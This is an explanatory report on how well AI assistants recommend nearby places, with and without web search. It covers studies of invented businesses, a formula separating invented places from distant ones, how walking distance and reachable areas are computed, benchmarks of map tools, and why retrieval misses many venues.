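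An assistant can also recommend a real, open business and get facts about it wrong. PPC Land's *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* describes an August 2026 study by Empirank, a marketing research firm, of 182 local businesses that an OpenAI model recommended with search on. Claims about the businesses' identity were 99.5% correct, but evidence contradicted at least one claim about 20 of the businesses (11.0%). Empirank had first dropped nine recommendations because it could not safely establish which business they meant. An invented business would probably be among those dropped, so the 99.5% figure is weak evidence of how often the model makes businesses up.

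### An independent comparison with and without search

Unlike the audits of Bali and of OpenAI's recommendations, *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) included a version without search. The researchers work at Northeastern University and declare no competing interests.

They asked the models for ten restaurants within 5 kilometres of the centre of each of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They repeated the request for 320 fictional users per neighbourhood, who differed in age, income, sex and where they lived. They compared the names with a database of real restaurants and counted every name without a match as a hallucination. Across five models without search, 31.1% of the names had no match. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna the rate was 24.3%, and a version of Luna with web search did significantly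 better in only two of the five cities.

That benefit is surprisingly small, given how much search reduced invented sources and errors about notable people in the tests by Fan and colleagues and by OpenAI. The matching rule may be one reason. Chen and colleagues give 5 kilometres as the boundary of their reference set, but their matching formula accepts places up to about 10 kilometres from the neighbourhood's centre. Under either limit, a real restaurant on the far side of Houston counts as a hallucination, so search could have replaced invented restaurants with real but distant ones without changing the hallucination rate.

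The database may also have made search look worse than it was. It dates from 2024, so restaurants that opened later, which a model can find by searching, look invented. Chen and colleagues repeated the matching with Yelp listings from April 2026 added and found that neighbourhoods' rates correlated almost perfectly with the original ones (r = 0.986). The same neighbourhoods therefore remained the worst, but the correlation doesn't show whether the overall rate changed, or whether the new listings changed the gap between Luna with search and Luna without it.

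The rate also counts each name only once, so a real restaurant that Luna suggested to all 320 users counts as much as an invented one that it suggested to a single user. The share of bad suggestions that a typical user would see could be much lower than 24.3%.

Results may also depend on the search engine. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on questions that were not about places. The model answered 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, but only 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DDG, two other search tools. Chen and colleagues used Luna through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, so their result for Luna with search may not apply to ChatGPT.

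### Causing an error and exposing one

As the made-up lists of ten cafés showed earlier, search can leave people with more cafés that are too far away without making the selection any worse. Two quantities separate that case from one in which search does make it worse. Let f be the share of an assistant's suggestions that are invented, and let d be the share of the *real* ones that are too far away. Leaving the other errors aside, every list then divides into three parts:

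- invented: f
- real but too far: (1 − f)d
- good: (1 − f)(1 − d)

If an assistant without search invents 40% of its cafés, and a third of the real ones are too far away, its list is 40% invented, 20% too far and 40% good. If search then removes every invention and changes nothing else, f falls to 0 and d stays at one third. The share that is too far rises from 20% to 33%, and the good share from 40% to 67%.

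The invented cafés had no location, so nobody could count them as too far away, and the assistant probably described many of them as "five minutes' walk" away. When search replaced them with real cafés, it exposed a weakness the assistant already had. Search introduces distance failures in the strict sense only if d rises.

Real data will usually show some of each. If f₀ and d₀ are the values without search and f₁ and d₁ the values with it, the change in the too-far share is

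(f₀ − f₁)d₀ + (1 − f₁)(d₁ − d₀)

The left-hand term is exposure, the increase from replacing invented places with real ones, and the right-hand term is the increase search causes by changing the selection. If d rose from one third to one half in the example, the too-far share would go from 20% to 50%. About 13 of those 30 points would come from exposure and about 17 from the change in selection.

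| Hypothetical list | f | d | Invented | Too far | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.4 | 1/3 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| With search, d unchanged | 0 | 1/3 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| With search, d lower | 0 | 1/5 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| With search, d higher | 0 | 1/2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In the row where d is one fifth, search makes the assistant much better at choosing nearby cafés. An experiment with this result would be easy to misread, because the too-far share is 20% both with and without search. In the row where d is one half, search makes the selection worse, but the user still gets more good cafés than before. In this example, search would leave the user with fewer good cafés than the assistant's memory did only if d exceeded 60%.

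One objection to treating d as a property of the assistant is that the cafés search adds may differ from those the model would have named anyway. Suppose a model without search names six real cafés, two of them too far away, and four invented ones. With search, it names the same six and replaces the four inventions with real cafés, three of them too far away. This raises d from one third to one half, although the original six suggestions are unchanged. By the strict definition, search has introduced distance failures, and that seems right, because the pages it found led to poorer choices than the model's memory did. But the people sent to those distant cafés would otherwise have received invented ones, so it is debatable whether they lost anything.

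The formula also shows why the result of Chen and colleagues cannot establish whether search makes Luna suggest more real restaurants that are too far away. If "too far" means beyond their cut-off and the database is complete, their rate is f + (1 − f)d. A rate of 24.3% could mean that 20% of the names are invented and about 5% of the real restaurants are too far away, or that no names are invented and 24.3% of the restaurants are too far away. Search could have moved Luna from one of these situations to the other without changing the rate.

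The same reasoning applies to closed cafés, wrong categories and broken constraints.

### How search could make distance worse

Search could raise d by widening the request to the whole city, as in OpenAI's San Francisco example. Some purpose-built systems also work this way. *LocalSearchBench* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for about 1.35 million businesses in nine Chinese cities. The tool identifies the city named in the query, then finds businesses whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request. A second model reorders them by relevance. No step measures how far a business is from the user. The best model tested answered only 35.6% of the benchmark's multi-step questions correctly, though wrong answers can have many causes besides distance.

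*ROAM* (Ye and Lin, 2026), a small study of travel planning, comes closer to a direct test. Ye and Lin had the same model plan three-day trips in four Chinese cities, once from memory and once with attractions that a tool had retrieved from a database by similarity of meaning. On sunny days, the average weighted distance between stops was 633 metres from memory and 2,101 metres with retrieval. With rain forecast, the distances were 560 and 1,556 metres. When Ye and Lin added software that grouped nearby attractions and ordered the route, the sunny-day distance fell to 677 metres, even though those plans had far more stops.

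This result is limited evidence because the tool searched 510 attractions in a database, not the web, and each query ran only once. The weighting counts a kilometre of driving as 160 metres and a kilometre on foot in full, so the gap may partly reflect how people would travel in each plan rather than how far apart the stops are. Distance between stops is also different from distance to the user. The explanation is still plausible, because a model trained on guidebooks may have learned which sights people visit together, and a search by meaning discards that knowledge.

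An assistant with web search can also confuse one business with another. Mapbox, which sells map data and routing, tested GPT-5.5 with web search for *From answers to addresses*. In 8 of 26 cases, the coordinates in the answer belonged to a different business with a similar name, more than a kilometre away. An assistant that uses such coordinates to decide what is nearby may send the user to a café that is too far away.

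Search doesn't supply the walking time either. Mapbox asked GPT-5.5 with web search whether one address in Milwaukee was within 15 minutes' walk of another. The points are 890 metres apart in a straight line, but the walk takes about 23 minutes because a valley with a railway and a river lies between them. The model wrongly answered yes in 9 of 18 runs. Mapbox has a product to sell and chose the case to make its point. It also didn't run the same model without search, which might have failed just as often, so the example shows that search didn't prevent the error but gives no evidence that search caused it.

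### How search could make distance better

But search can also find a nearby café that is too obscure for the model to name without it, if the query mentions the district and the café has a web page. The page normally gives an address, so the model can discard a café that is plainly in the wrong part of town.

Assistants respond to location at the level of cities. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026) compared the businesses that ChatGPT named for "near me" questions with different declared locations. Two identical requests shared 23% of the names, and two requests with different declared locations shared 4%. Of all the businesses recommended, 96% appeared in only one of 15 cities. The overlap would be far higher if ChatGPT ignored the declared city and listed nationally famous names. But all of these businesses could be in the right city and still be an hour's walk from the user.

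A hard limit on the search area works better than a hint. *Revisiting General Map Search via Generative Point-of-Interest Retrieval* (2026) describes a language model that finds places by generating their identification codes, and it can produce codes for places far from the user. The first part of each code stands for an area, so the researchers fix that part to match the user's location, which prevents the model from choosing anything outside the area. They make the area smaller for queries that call for somewhere close.

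Chen and colleagues obtained a similar effect by giving each model a list of 100 real restaurants within 5 kilometres and telling it to choose ten. The hallucination rate fell to 0.0%. The list excluded both invented and distant places, but ordinary web search isn't guaranteed to exclude either.

### An experiment that could tell

The evidence so far doesn't show whether search raises d, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. To find out, a researcher could run the comparison outlined earlier, with search on and off during the same week. Each request would state an exact starting point, a time of day and a limit such as ten minutes on foot, and ask for a fixed number of cafés. The assistant should be allowed to name fewer, and the researcher should record when it does, because an assistant that names only one café it is sure of could have a very low d and still be little help.

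People who don't know which answers used search would then sort every suggestion into the five errors. They could phone or visit each place to confirm that it exists and is still open, since online sources misled the assistants about closed venues. They could measure the walk along the streets with routing software. For this purpose, the important comparison is between d in the two conditions, calculated over real cafés only.

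One request per condition would not be enough, because a difference between one answer with search and one without may be only the usual variation. When Pitenin repeated identical requests, an average of 22% to 45% of all the venues in two lists appeared in both, depending on the assistant. To detect a rise in d from 33% to 43% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 370 real cafés in each condition, if suggestions were independent. With 40% of the memory-based cafés invented, getting that many real ones without search would take more than 600 suggestions. Cafés in the same answer often come from the same page, so suggestions are not independent and the true number would be higher.

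The researcher should also log whether the model searched at all. In Mapbox's test of travel times, GPT-5.5 had a search tool but used it in only a third of runs. A developer can measure the effect of turning search on by comparing answers with the setting on and off. Comparing runs in which the model searched with runs in which it didn't is less reliable, because the model may search more often for harder requests.

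A variation would remove the effect of f. Whenever the model without search invented a café, the researcher would strike it out and ask for another until the list had five real ones. Both lists would then have f = 0, so any difference in the number of distant cafés would be a difference in d. This could take many requests if the model kept inventing cafés, and the replacements may be worse than its first answers, so the variation would only supplement the ordinary comparison.

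Chen and colleagues may be able to answer part of this question by matching the names from GPT-6 Luna against up-to-date restaurant listings for each whole metropolitan area, with no distance limit. Many of the names now counted as hallucinations might belong to real restaurants that are too far from the neighbourhood in question. Common names would cause some false matches, and 5 kilometres is a generous limit for anyone on foot, but the matching would give separate estimates of f and d with search and without.

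If d were higher with search, the logs would help to find the cause. A query that left out the district would suggest that the model had worded the search badly. A citywide list of the best cafés would suggest a problem with the search engine's ranking. If the pages included a closer place and the model didn't choose it, the problem would be the model's final choice.

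## What "within walking distance" means and how it is computed

Any test of whether an assistant sends people too far needs a rule for "too far". The rule could use any of four quantities:

- **Straight-line distance** is the shortest distance over the earth's surface, as a bird would fly it.
- **Network distance** follows the streets and paths instead.
- **Walking time** is the length of the route divided by the person's speed, plus any waiting at crossings.
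- **Reachable area** is everywhere the person can get to within a given time. Map software usually calls it an isochrone.

The straight-line distance requires only two pairs of coordinates. The others also require a street map, and the last two require a walking speed.

### From coordinates to minutes

Movable Type, a reference site for calculations with latitude and longitude, gives the haversine formula for the straight-line distance d between two points:

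a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2)

d = 2R · arcsin(√a)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and R is the earth's mean radius, 6,371 km. All angles are in radians. Over a distance that someone might walk, the earth is almost flat, so Pythagoras' theorem gives nearly the same answer:

d ≈ R · √(Δφ² + (Δλ · cos φₘ)²)

where φₘ is the average of the two latitudes. The cosine is needed because lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a degree of longitude covers less ground in London than at the equator.

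Suppose a user is at latitude 51.5°, roughly that of London, and a café is 0.01° north and 0.01° east. An angle of 0.01° is 0.0001745 radians and the Earth's radius is 6,371 km, so the café is 6,371 × 0.0001745 = 1.11 km to the north. It is 1.11 × cos 51.5° = 0.69 km to the east, and the straight-line distance is √(1.11² + 0.69²) = 1.31 km. At 5 km/h, that takes about 16 minutes. But if the route along the streets is 1.4 times as long as the straight line, the walk is 1.83 km and takes 22 minutes. The café is then within a 20-minute limit only if the distance is measured in a straight line.

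A more exact formula would make no practical difference. According to Movable Type, treating the earth as a sphere typically causes an error of up to 0.3%. That is about 4 metres here, while following the streets adds more than 500 metres. Leaving out the cosine would be a worse mistake, putting the café 1.57 km away.

### Rivers, railways and hills

The ratio of network distance to straight-line distance is called circuity, or the detour index in *Active-travel modelling* (2023), and is never less than 1. *The Morphology and Circuity of Walkable and Drivable Street Networks* (Boeing, 2019) measured it for 40 US cities by simulating 50,000 random walking routes in each, using OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. The average walking route was 1.14 times the straight-line distance in Manhattan, 1.18 times in Chicago and about 1.4 times in Redmond and Sugar Land, two suburbs with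 winding residential streets. The factor of 1.4 in the worked example is therefore towards the high end. With Manhattan's factor, the same café would be 18 minutes away and within the limit.

Boeing's figures are averages over whole cities, and a single barrier can lengthen a short walk by a much larger proportion. In Mapbox's Milwaukee example, a railway and a river turned a straight-line distance of 890 metres into a 23-minute walk, or about 1.9 km at 5 km/h. The walk is more than twice the straight-line distance, a ratio well above any of Boeing's averages.

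Driving distance is a poor substitute for walking distance. In most of the cities, walking routes were more direct because pedestrians can cross parks, cut between buildings and go either way along a one-way street. In Kansas City they were much less direct, partly because the map had seven bridges over the Missouri River for cars and only one for pedestrians. The bridge between San Diego and Coronado is for cars only, so a walker has to go around the bay. An assistant that checks only driving directions could reject a café that is a short walk through a park, or suggest one across a bridge that the user can't cross on foot.

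Hills can lengthen a route as well as slow the walker. Boeing attributes San Diego's indirect walking routes partly to its hills and canyons, because many paths lead into the canyons without crossing them. If the café in the example had Manhattan's more direct factor of 1.14 but a steep climb slowed the user from 5 to 4 km/h, the walk would take 22 minutes instead of 18. Boeing also cites a Calgary study that found longer walking routes in winter, when people avoided icy shortcuts.

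The result also depends on the map. *Active-travel modelling* compared several street networks for walking and cycling. Among those without custom weightings, the network from Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency, gave the least direct routes. If a map lacks a footpath, routing software will overestimate the walk.

People don't always take the shortest route. *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (2022) examined walks within a square mile around Kannai station in Yokohama, Japan. About a quarter of the walks used at least a third more street segments than necessary. One person took a longer route along streets with greenery. The study counted segments, not metres, but the result suggests that computed walking times are often a little too short for people in no hurry.

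### Whose walking distance?

Routing services use different walking speeds. HERE's *How to customize walking speed* says that its router's default is 1 metre per second, or 3.6 km/h, which developers can change. In its example, a walk of 770 metres takes 770 seconds, almost 13 minutes, at the default speed. At 1.42 metres per second, the same walk takes 544 seconds, or about nine minutes. A café at the end of that walk would therefore meet a ten-minute limit only at the faster speed.

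The open-source router Valhalla uses a walking speed of 5.1 km/h. Amazon's routing service allows any speed from 1.8 to 7.2 km/h, according to the AWS documentation page *RoutePedestrianOptions*. The next table applies these speeds to the 1.83 km route from the worked example.

| Walking speed | Time for 1.83 km | Distance covered in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 km/h | 61 minutes | 0.6 km |
| 3.6 km/h | 31 minutes | 1.2 km |
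| 5.1 km/h | 22 minutes | 1.7 km |
| 7.2 km/h | 15 minutes | 2.4 km |

Only the fastest walker in the table reaches the café within 20 minutes. The slowest walks a quarter as far as the fastest in that time.

People differ in which routes they can use, as well as in how fast they walk. Valhalla has a wheelchair setting that changes the default speed, the maximum distance and the penalty for steps. The penalty makes routes with steps less likely, but doesn't rule them out or add to the estimated time. Developers can also set Valhalla to avoid hills, even if the route becomes longer, or to favor streets with lighting. By default it doesn't take lighting into account, so someone walking home at night may want a longer route than the one it returns. An assistant can use these settings to suit the user only if it has information about what the user needs.

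### The area within reach

A routing engine can calculate the walking time to each café separately, or it can follow every street outwards from the starting point up to a set walking time. The second method produces an isochrone, which marks the area a person can reach within that time. MapColonies' documentation for Valhalla, one such engine, lists this as a separate function from routing between two points.

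A common shortcut is to treat everything inside a circle as within walking distance. At 5 km/h a person covers 1.67 km in 20 minutes, so an assistant might search for cafés within a radius of 1.67 km. But if every route is 1.4 times as long as the straight line, the person can get only 1.19 km from the start in any direction. The reachable area is (1/1.4)² of the circle, or about half, so if cafés are spread evenly, about half of those in the circle are too far away. With Manhattan's factor of 1.14, nearly a quarter would still be too far away.

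The circle still works as a first filter. The route is never shorter than the straight line, so a café outside the circle can't be within a 20-minute walk, provided that the coordinates and the speed are right. A café inside the circle may be more than 20 minutes away on foot, so its route has to be checked. A real isochrone is irregular because it extends farther along straight streets and may stop at a riverbank.

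### Why similar text and a shared city name are not distances

Many search systems compare a request with a page by turning each into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program that does this is called a text encoder. A usual measure of similarity between vectors q and e is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

This formula doesn't include distance on the ground. Two cafés with the same description get the same score, even if one is next door and the other is across the city. Adding the word "near" to the request doesn't help much. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "near restaurants" may describe places throughout a city. Before testing whether models could locate places from descriptions, it filtered out those whose matching places were too scattered.

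Encoders learn some geography from text, but places that are often mentioned together aren't always close together. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, note that "Sydney" appears in writing more often with distant Melbourne than with Canada Bay, one of its suburbs. They tested how well five encoders could match place names in news articles and Wikipedia pages to the correct entries among about 51,000 places. When asked for descriptions of Australia, one encoder ranked Nelson in New Zealand above every major Australian city and put Austria in its top ten.

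The researchers then made the search go through a hierarchy, from continents to countries, provinces and cities. This greatly improved the choice of country. On a set of news articles about epidemics, one encoder's rate of correct countries rose from 26% to 84%. But the hierarchy often made the exact location worse, and with or without the hierarchy, no encoder placed more than 56% of the names within 161 km (100 miles) of the correct location on any dataset. The entries stopped at cities and similar districts, and Horde-Vo and colleagues didn't train the encoders for the task, so a specialised encoder might do better. But judging whether a place is within a ten-minute walk requires an accuracy of a few hundred metres.

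Whether two places are in the same city is an even cruder measure of walking distance. In Boeing's simulation, the average walking route between two random points in Chicago was 18.4 km, which would take more than three and a half hours at 5 km/h. Even in St Augustine, Florida, the city with the shortest average, the route was 3.9 km, or a 47-minute walk.

An assistant may rely on the city name even when the request is more specific. In *GS-QA*, Saeedan, Rashid and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for four-star hotels within 50 km of the University of California, Riverside, in the direction of Los Angeles airport. It named popular hotels in Riverside and nearby cities. It gave the same answer when they replaced the airport with Las Vegas, which is in the opposite direction. The hotels matched only the words "hotel" and "Riverside" in the question. The example seems to date from GPT-4, an older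 model.

Place search therefore has to treat meaning and location as separate conditions. *SemaSK* (Zhang and Qi, 2025) describes restaurants and other places as objects with both textual and spatial attributes, and uses a language model to match the text better than keywords can. *Revisiting General Map Search via Generative Point-of-Interest Retrieval* restricts its model to codes of places that exist in its database, which rules out invented places, but it still needed a separate limit on location.

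### What happens when a model gets map tools

*LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models answer spatial questions without a map. Its 82 questions are all about West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana. Seventy of them cover seven operations, with ten questions for each.

| Operation | What the model has to do | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Geocoding | Turn a name or address into coordinates | Within 50 metres |
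| Reverse geocoding | Turn coordinates into a place or address | The right place or address |
| Directionality | Give the compass direction from one place to another | The right one of eight directions |
| Routing | Give the travel distance between two places | Within 1%, or within 1 metre |
| Range search | List the places inside an area | F1 score |
| Nearest-neighbour search | List a given number of closest places | F1 score |
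| Spatial join | Match two sets of places by distance, such as every pub within 200 metres of a car repair shop | F1 score |

The F1 score gives partial credit for lists. It is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of listed places that are correct and R is the share of correct places that the model listed. The other 12 questions use looser language, such as a nickname for a building or "a short bike ride".

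Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 3.1% on the 70 questions. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%. Setting Luna's reasoning to high raised its score only to 4.3% and increased its time per question from 6 seconds to 28. Nearly all of Luna's 3.1% came from directionality questions, of which it got 20% right. Guessing among the eight possible directions would get 12.5%.

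These figures are low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that places a café 60 metres from its true position gets no credit, although a user would probably find it. But most errors seem to have been larger than that. In a preliminary test of Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in four cities, the average errors ranged from hundreds of metres to several kilometres, and 500 metres is more than half of a ten-minute walk. The errors were generally larger in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York.

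Choudhary and colleagues then gave the models Limo, a set of 12 tools. The model chooses which tools to use and in what order, while ordinary map software does the calculations. A request for a café within a ten-minute walk could work like this:

1. The model gets the starting point from the device's location or by geocoding an address. (Knowing which starting point the user means is a separate problem.)
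2. It asks for a walking isochrone of ten minutes around that point.
3. It searches inside the isochrone for places that the map labels as cafés.
4. It requests a walking route to each candidate, which gives the distance and the time.

Limo gives each place or area an identifier, which the model passes to the next tool instead of coordinates. The search tool does not look up place names itself, so if the model hasn't found the starting point, it gets an error and can try again. A tool that did look up names might return a believable list of cafés around the wrong place. Limo has one tool that finds the nearest place by straight-line distance and another that uses travel distance, so the model still has to choose the right one.

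With Limo, Luna scored 99.3%. It answered every geocoding, reverse geocoding, directionality and routing question correctly, and its lowest score was 97.2%, on spatial joins. In one spatial join question, it twice searched for a category of business as if it were a name. The average time per question hardly changed, but the cost roughly doubled, to $0.00042. More reasoning again made little difference. Other companies' models scored between 92.2% and 100%, but OpenAI's older open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B scored only 73.6% and had more failed tool calls.

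The result depended on which tools the model had. Choudhary and colleagues also tried Luna with two other open-source tool sets, NERV and a-tsitanov, on the same map data.

| Tool set | Accuracy | Tool calls per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limo | 99.3% | 2.66 | 19,200 |
| a-tsitanov | 75.8% | 4.10 | 46,900 |
| NERV | 50.8% | 5.32 | 32,200 |

The a-tsitanov set has no routing tool, and Luna scored zero on routing with it, losing about 14 points from that alone. The set lets the model write its own database queries, but that wasn't enough to replace a router. NERV has no tool for spatial joins, and Luna scored zero on those. Part of the gap may instead come from NERV's router, which differs from the one that supplied the correct answers. With a tolerance of 1%, a sensible route that differs slightly would count as wrong. Even with every tool it needs, an assistant may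 fail at a longer task that combines them.

Limo also had the advantage that the correct answers came from the same map extract, geocoder and router that it uses. The 99.3% therefore measures whether Luna can operate the tools. An out-of-date map would not lower the score, because recommending a closed café that was still on the map would count as correct.

The 70 questions also don't test the isochrone step. The ten range searches use five circles and five rectangles, so a model could answer them all without working out where someone can walk in ten minutes. The 12 looser questions come closer to testing this, and Luna scored 95.8% on them with Limo at the low reasoning setting. But the researchers kept only vague phrases whose reasonable readings all give the same answer. In the question about a cinema "a short bike ride" away, the nearest cinema is far closer than the next one, so the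 answer is the same whether "short" means five minutes or fifteen. The exact limit would matter to a user choosing among cafés eight, twelve and eighteen minutes away.

They left out subjective conditions such as "quiet" because no database could be used to verify the answers, so the quiet vegetarian café from the running example would have been excluded. The test used ten questions per operation, each run three times, in one city, so it can't show how the tools would perform where the map is less complete.

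LimoBench is strong evidence that language models need help with distance, but the help it tested was a spatial database with a router. No model in the study had web search, so the gain of 96 points can't be credited to search, although a web page might have supplied an address or coordinates for some of the questions.

### Planning a walk through Paris

Directions are even harder than distances because every step has to connect with the next. Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs plan paths in the real world?*, asked three models of that time for six routes starting at George Mason University, including walks across the campus. All three made errors on every route. In one case, Gemini treated two roads as connected when they were 8.8 miles apart.

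Amendola, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Walkability and Urban Discovery*, built a system called WalkRAG to avoid such errors. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message and decides whether the user wants a route or information. For information, the system searches a fixed collection of about 38.6 million text passages and gives the model the three closest in meaning. For a route, it finds the coordinates of both ends and obtains three walking routes from a router. It then picks the one with the highest walkability score:

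WS = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ / τ

The score has four indicators: pavements, air quality, greenery and accessibility for disabled people. For each one, the system counts relevant features on every segment of the route, up to a maximum of τ = 5, and takes the average, cᵢ. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are equal unless the user has preferences. With equal weights, averages of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The score doesn't include length, so a "walkable" route here is a pleasant one and may be longer than the alternatives.

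The researchers tested the system in Paris with ten route requests and 30 questions about places along the way, and compared it with the same model working from memory.

| | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, from memory | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Routes, WalkRAG | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Information, from memory | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Information, WalkRAG | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Without a search tool, the model gave directions from memory that went in loops or jumped between 1.7 and 8.6 km away from the intended path. On a walk to the Jardin des Plantes, a botanical garden, it suggested stopping at the Café de la Paix, which is a real café but too far away, at 3.9 km from the garden. WalkRAG's partly correct routes had small omissions, mostly repeated instructions that the language model dropped when it turned the router's output into sentences.

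The text search helped with facts, but the improvement in the routes came entirely from the map data and the router. In three of WalkRAG's five incorrect answers about places, the search had found nothing relevant. The test covered ten routes in one well-mapped city and used a small model from 2024, so it gives little idea of how often a current assistant would give wrong directions without map data. Amendola and colleagues also didn't test a version with text search but no router, which would have shown directly whether retrieving text about Paris improves a model's routes through the city.

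## How retrieval and ranking select places

A routing tool can only measure the walk to cafés that the assistant has already found. To find them, the assistant has to decide to search, word a query, receive ranked results and read some of the pages. A suitable café next door can be missed at any of these steps, and usually only a new search will find it.

### Deciding whether to search

An assistant may search the web for a question one time and answer it from memory another. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (CJR, 2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, gives an example. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Wired magazine asked several assistants about the capture, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Wired blamed the model's training data, which ended in September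 2024. But when the Tow Center gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. The model's training had almost certainly not changed in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search.

This is only one pair of answers, and two days of heavy news coverage may have made a search more likely the second time. But a café that changed its opening hours last month gets no such coverage.

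Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't do it for every request. Automated routing systems determine when to search, and CJR reports that companies don't disclose exactly how these systems work. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged a question about Maduro as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on the answer.

How good are these decisions in general? Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had seven models describe 500 people, things and other entities that users had mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations. Each model did the task without search, with compulsory search and with a free choice. A language model then scored the factual accuracy of each description from 0 to 1. The gain from searching for an entity x is

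Δ(x) = s_search(x) − s_memory(x)

An ideal model would search only when Δ(x) is positive. The last column of the table shows the score it would get.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself | How often it chose to search | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
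| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |

GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the entities, close to the ideal 39%, but scored no better than if it had never searched, because it searched for the wrong ones. Searching also lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score in 32% of the cases where it already scored high from memory.

The hindsight scores are somewhat too high because they take the better of two results for each entity, and some of the difference between the two is due to chance. Even so, Mistral's score shows what a model can lose by never searching when it can.

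Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the open models' internal states. For most of these models, the classifiers were better than the model's own statements at predicting whether its memory would be good enough. They were much less reliable at predicting whether a search would help, because that also depends on what the search returns. For example, a model asked about a little-known café needs to search but may find nothing.

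Models can also search too much. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. When a user asks for a café that is open now, however, an unnecessary search mostly adds delay and expense, while skipping a needed search means the model gives opening hours from memory.

### Wording the query

A search engine ranks results by how well they match the query it receives. If the query leaves out the user's location or walking limit, even excellent ranking can't make up for the omission. For example, "best vegetarian cafés San Francisco" doesn't include a starting point for measuring walking distance.

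Suppose a city has 1,000 cafés that match the query, and 12 of them are within a ten-minute walk. If the search returns 20 cafés without regard to distance, there is about a 78% chance that none of the 20 is that close. In that case, even a perfect ranking would only put the best of the distant cafés first.

The model still has the user's full request, so it could reject all 20 and search again with the name of the district. Assistants can search in several rounds. In an example from OpenAI, ChatGPT searches for news about a type of cancer drug, then uses what it finds to search for a conference presentation about one compound. But the model may treat a list of well-reviewed vegetarian cafés as a good enough answer and stop there.

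Rewriting a query can help or hurt even when it keeps all of the user's conditions. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) tested rewriting by language models on three standard collections of search queries. Rewriting made the top ten results 5.1% better for poorly worded queries, because it replaced their terms with standard ones. It made the results 9.0% worse for well-worded queries, because the new words matched the documents less well. None of the collections was about finding a café, but a user who asks for a "quiet" café could get worse results in the same way if the model searches for a "cosy" one.

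Small changes in the user's wording can also change which places an assistant lists. When Pitenin repeated identical requests about Bali to Perplexity, an average of 40% of the venues named in either of two lists appeared in both. Rewording the requests without changing their meaning reduced the overlap to 19%. Gemini's fell from 45% to 30%, while Claude's hardly changed. The audit doesn't show how much of this came from different search queries and how much from the writing of the answer. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of which pages AI search engines cite, found that most of the variation in citations arises in retrieval, before the engine writes its answer.

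### Places the search never finds

If a search engine's index (its store of collected pages) has no pages about a café, the café can't appear in the results, however well the model words the query.

Pitenin's audit shows how few places get through. The four assistants made 9,791 recommendations but named only 689 of the 4,776 venues, so 85.6% never appeared. Even among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, 72.6% never did. If the assistants had picked venues at random, they would have missed only about 13%:

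e^(−9,791 / 4,776) ≈ 0.13

A gap this large means that the assistants kept returning to a small part of the market. Some gap would be expected, because recommendations shouldn't be random and many of the venues wouldn't have suited the eight types of customer in the test.

Pitenin then compared the features of venues that the assistants named with those of venues they didn't, and expressed the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.92 for having a website means that the odds of a recommendation were 1.92 times as high for a venue with a website as for an otherwise similar venue without one. The ratios for reviews, mentions and star ratings compare venues one standard deviation apart on that measure.

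| Feature of the venue | Odds ratio for being recommended | Odds ratio for being named first, among recommended venues |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| Number of reviews | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Lists a price | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Mentions on the web | 1.44 | 0.92 (not significant) |
| Star rating | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.17 |

A good rating helped a venue come first among those in the answer, but didn't help it get into the answer. Pitenin argues that the search has to find something written about a venue before the model can compare its quality with that of others. The data can't prove this, because well-run cafés may both have a website and attract attention in other ways. The finding that websites and reviews matter also suits the commercial interests of Norly, which sponsored the study. Distance isn't in the table because the requests named an area but gave no starting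 point.

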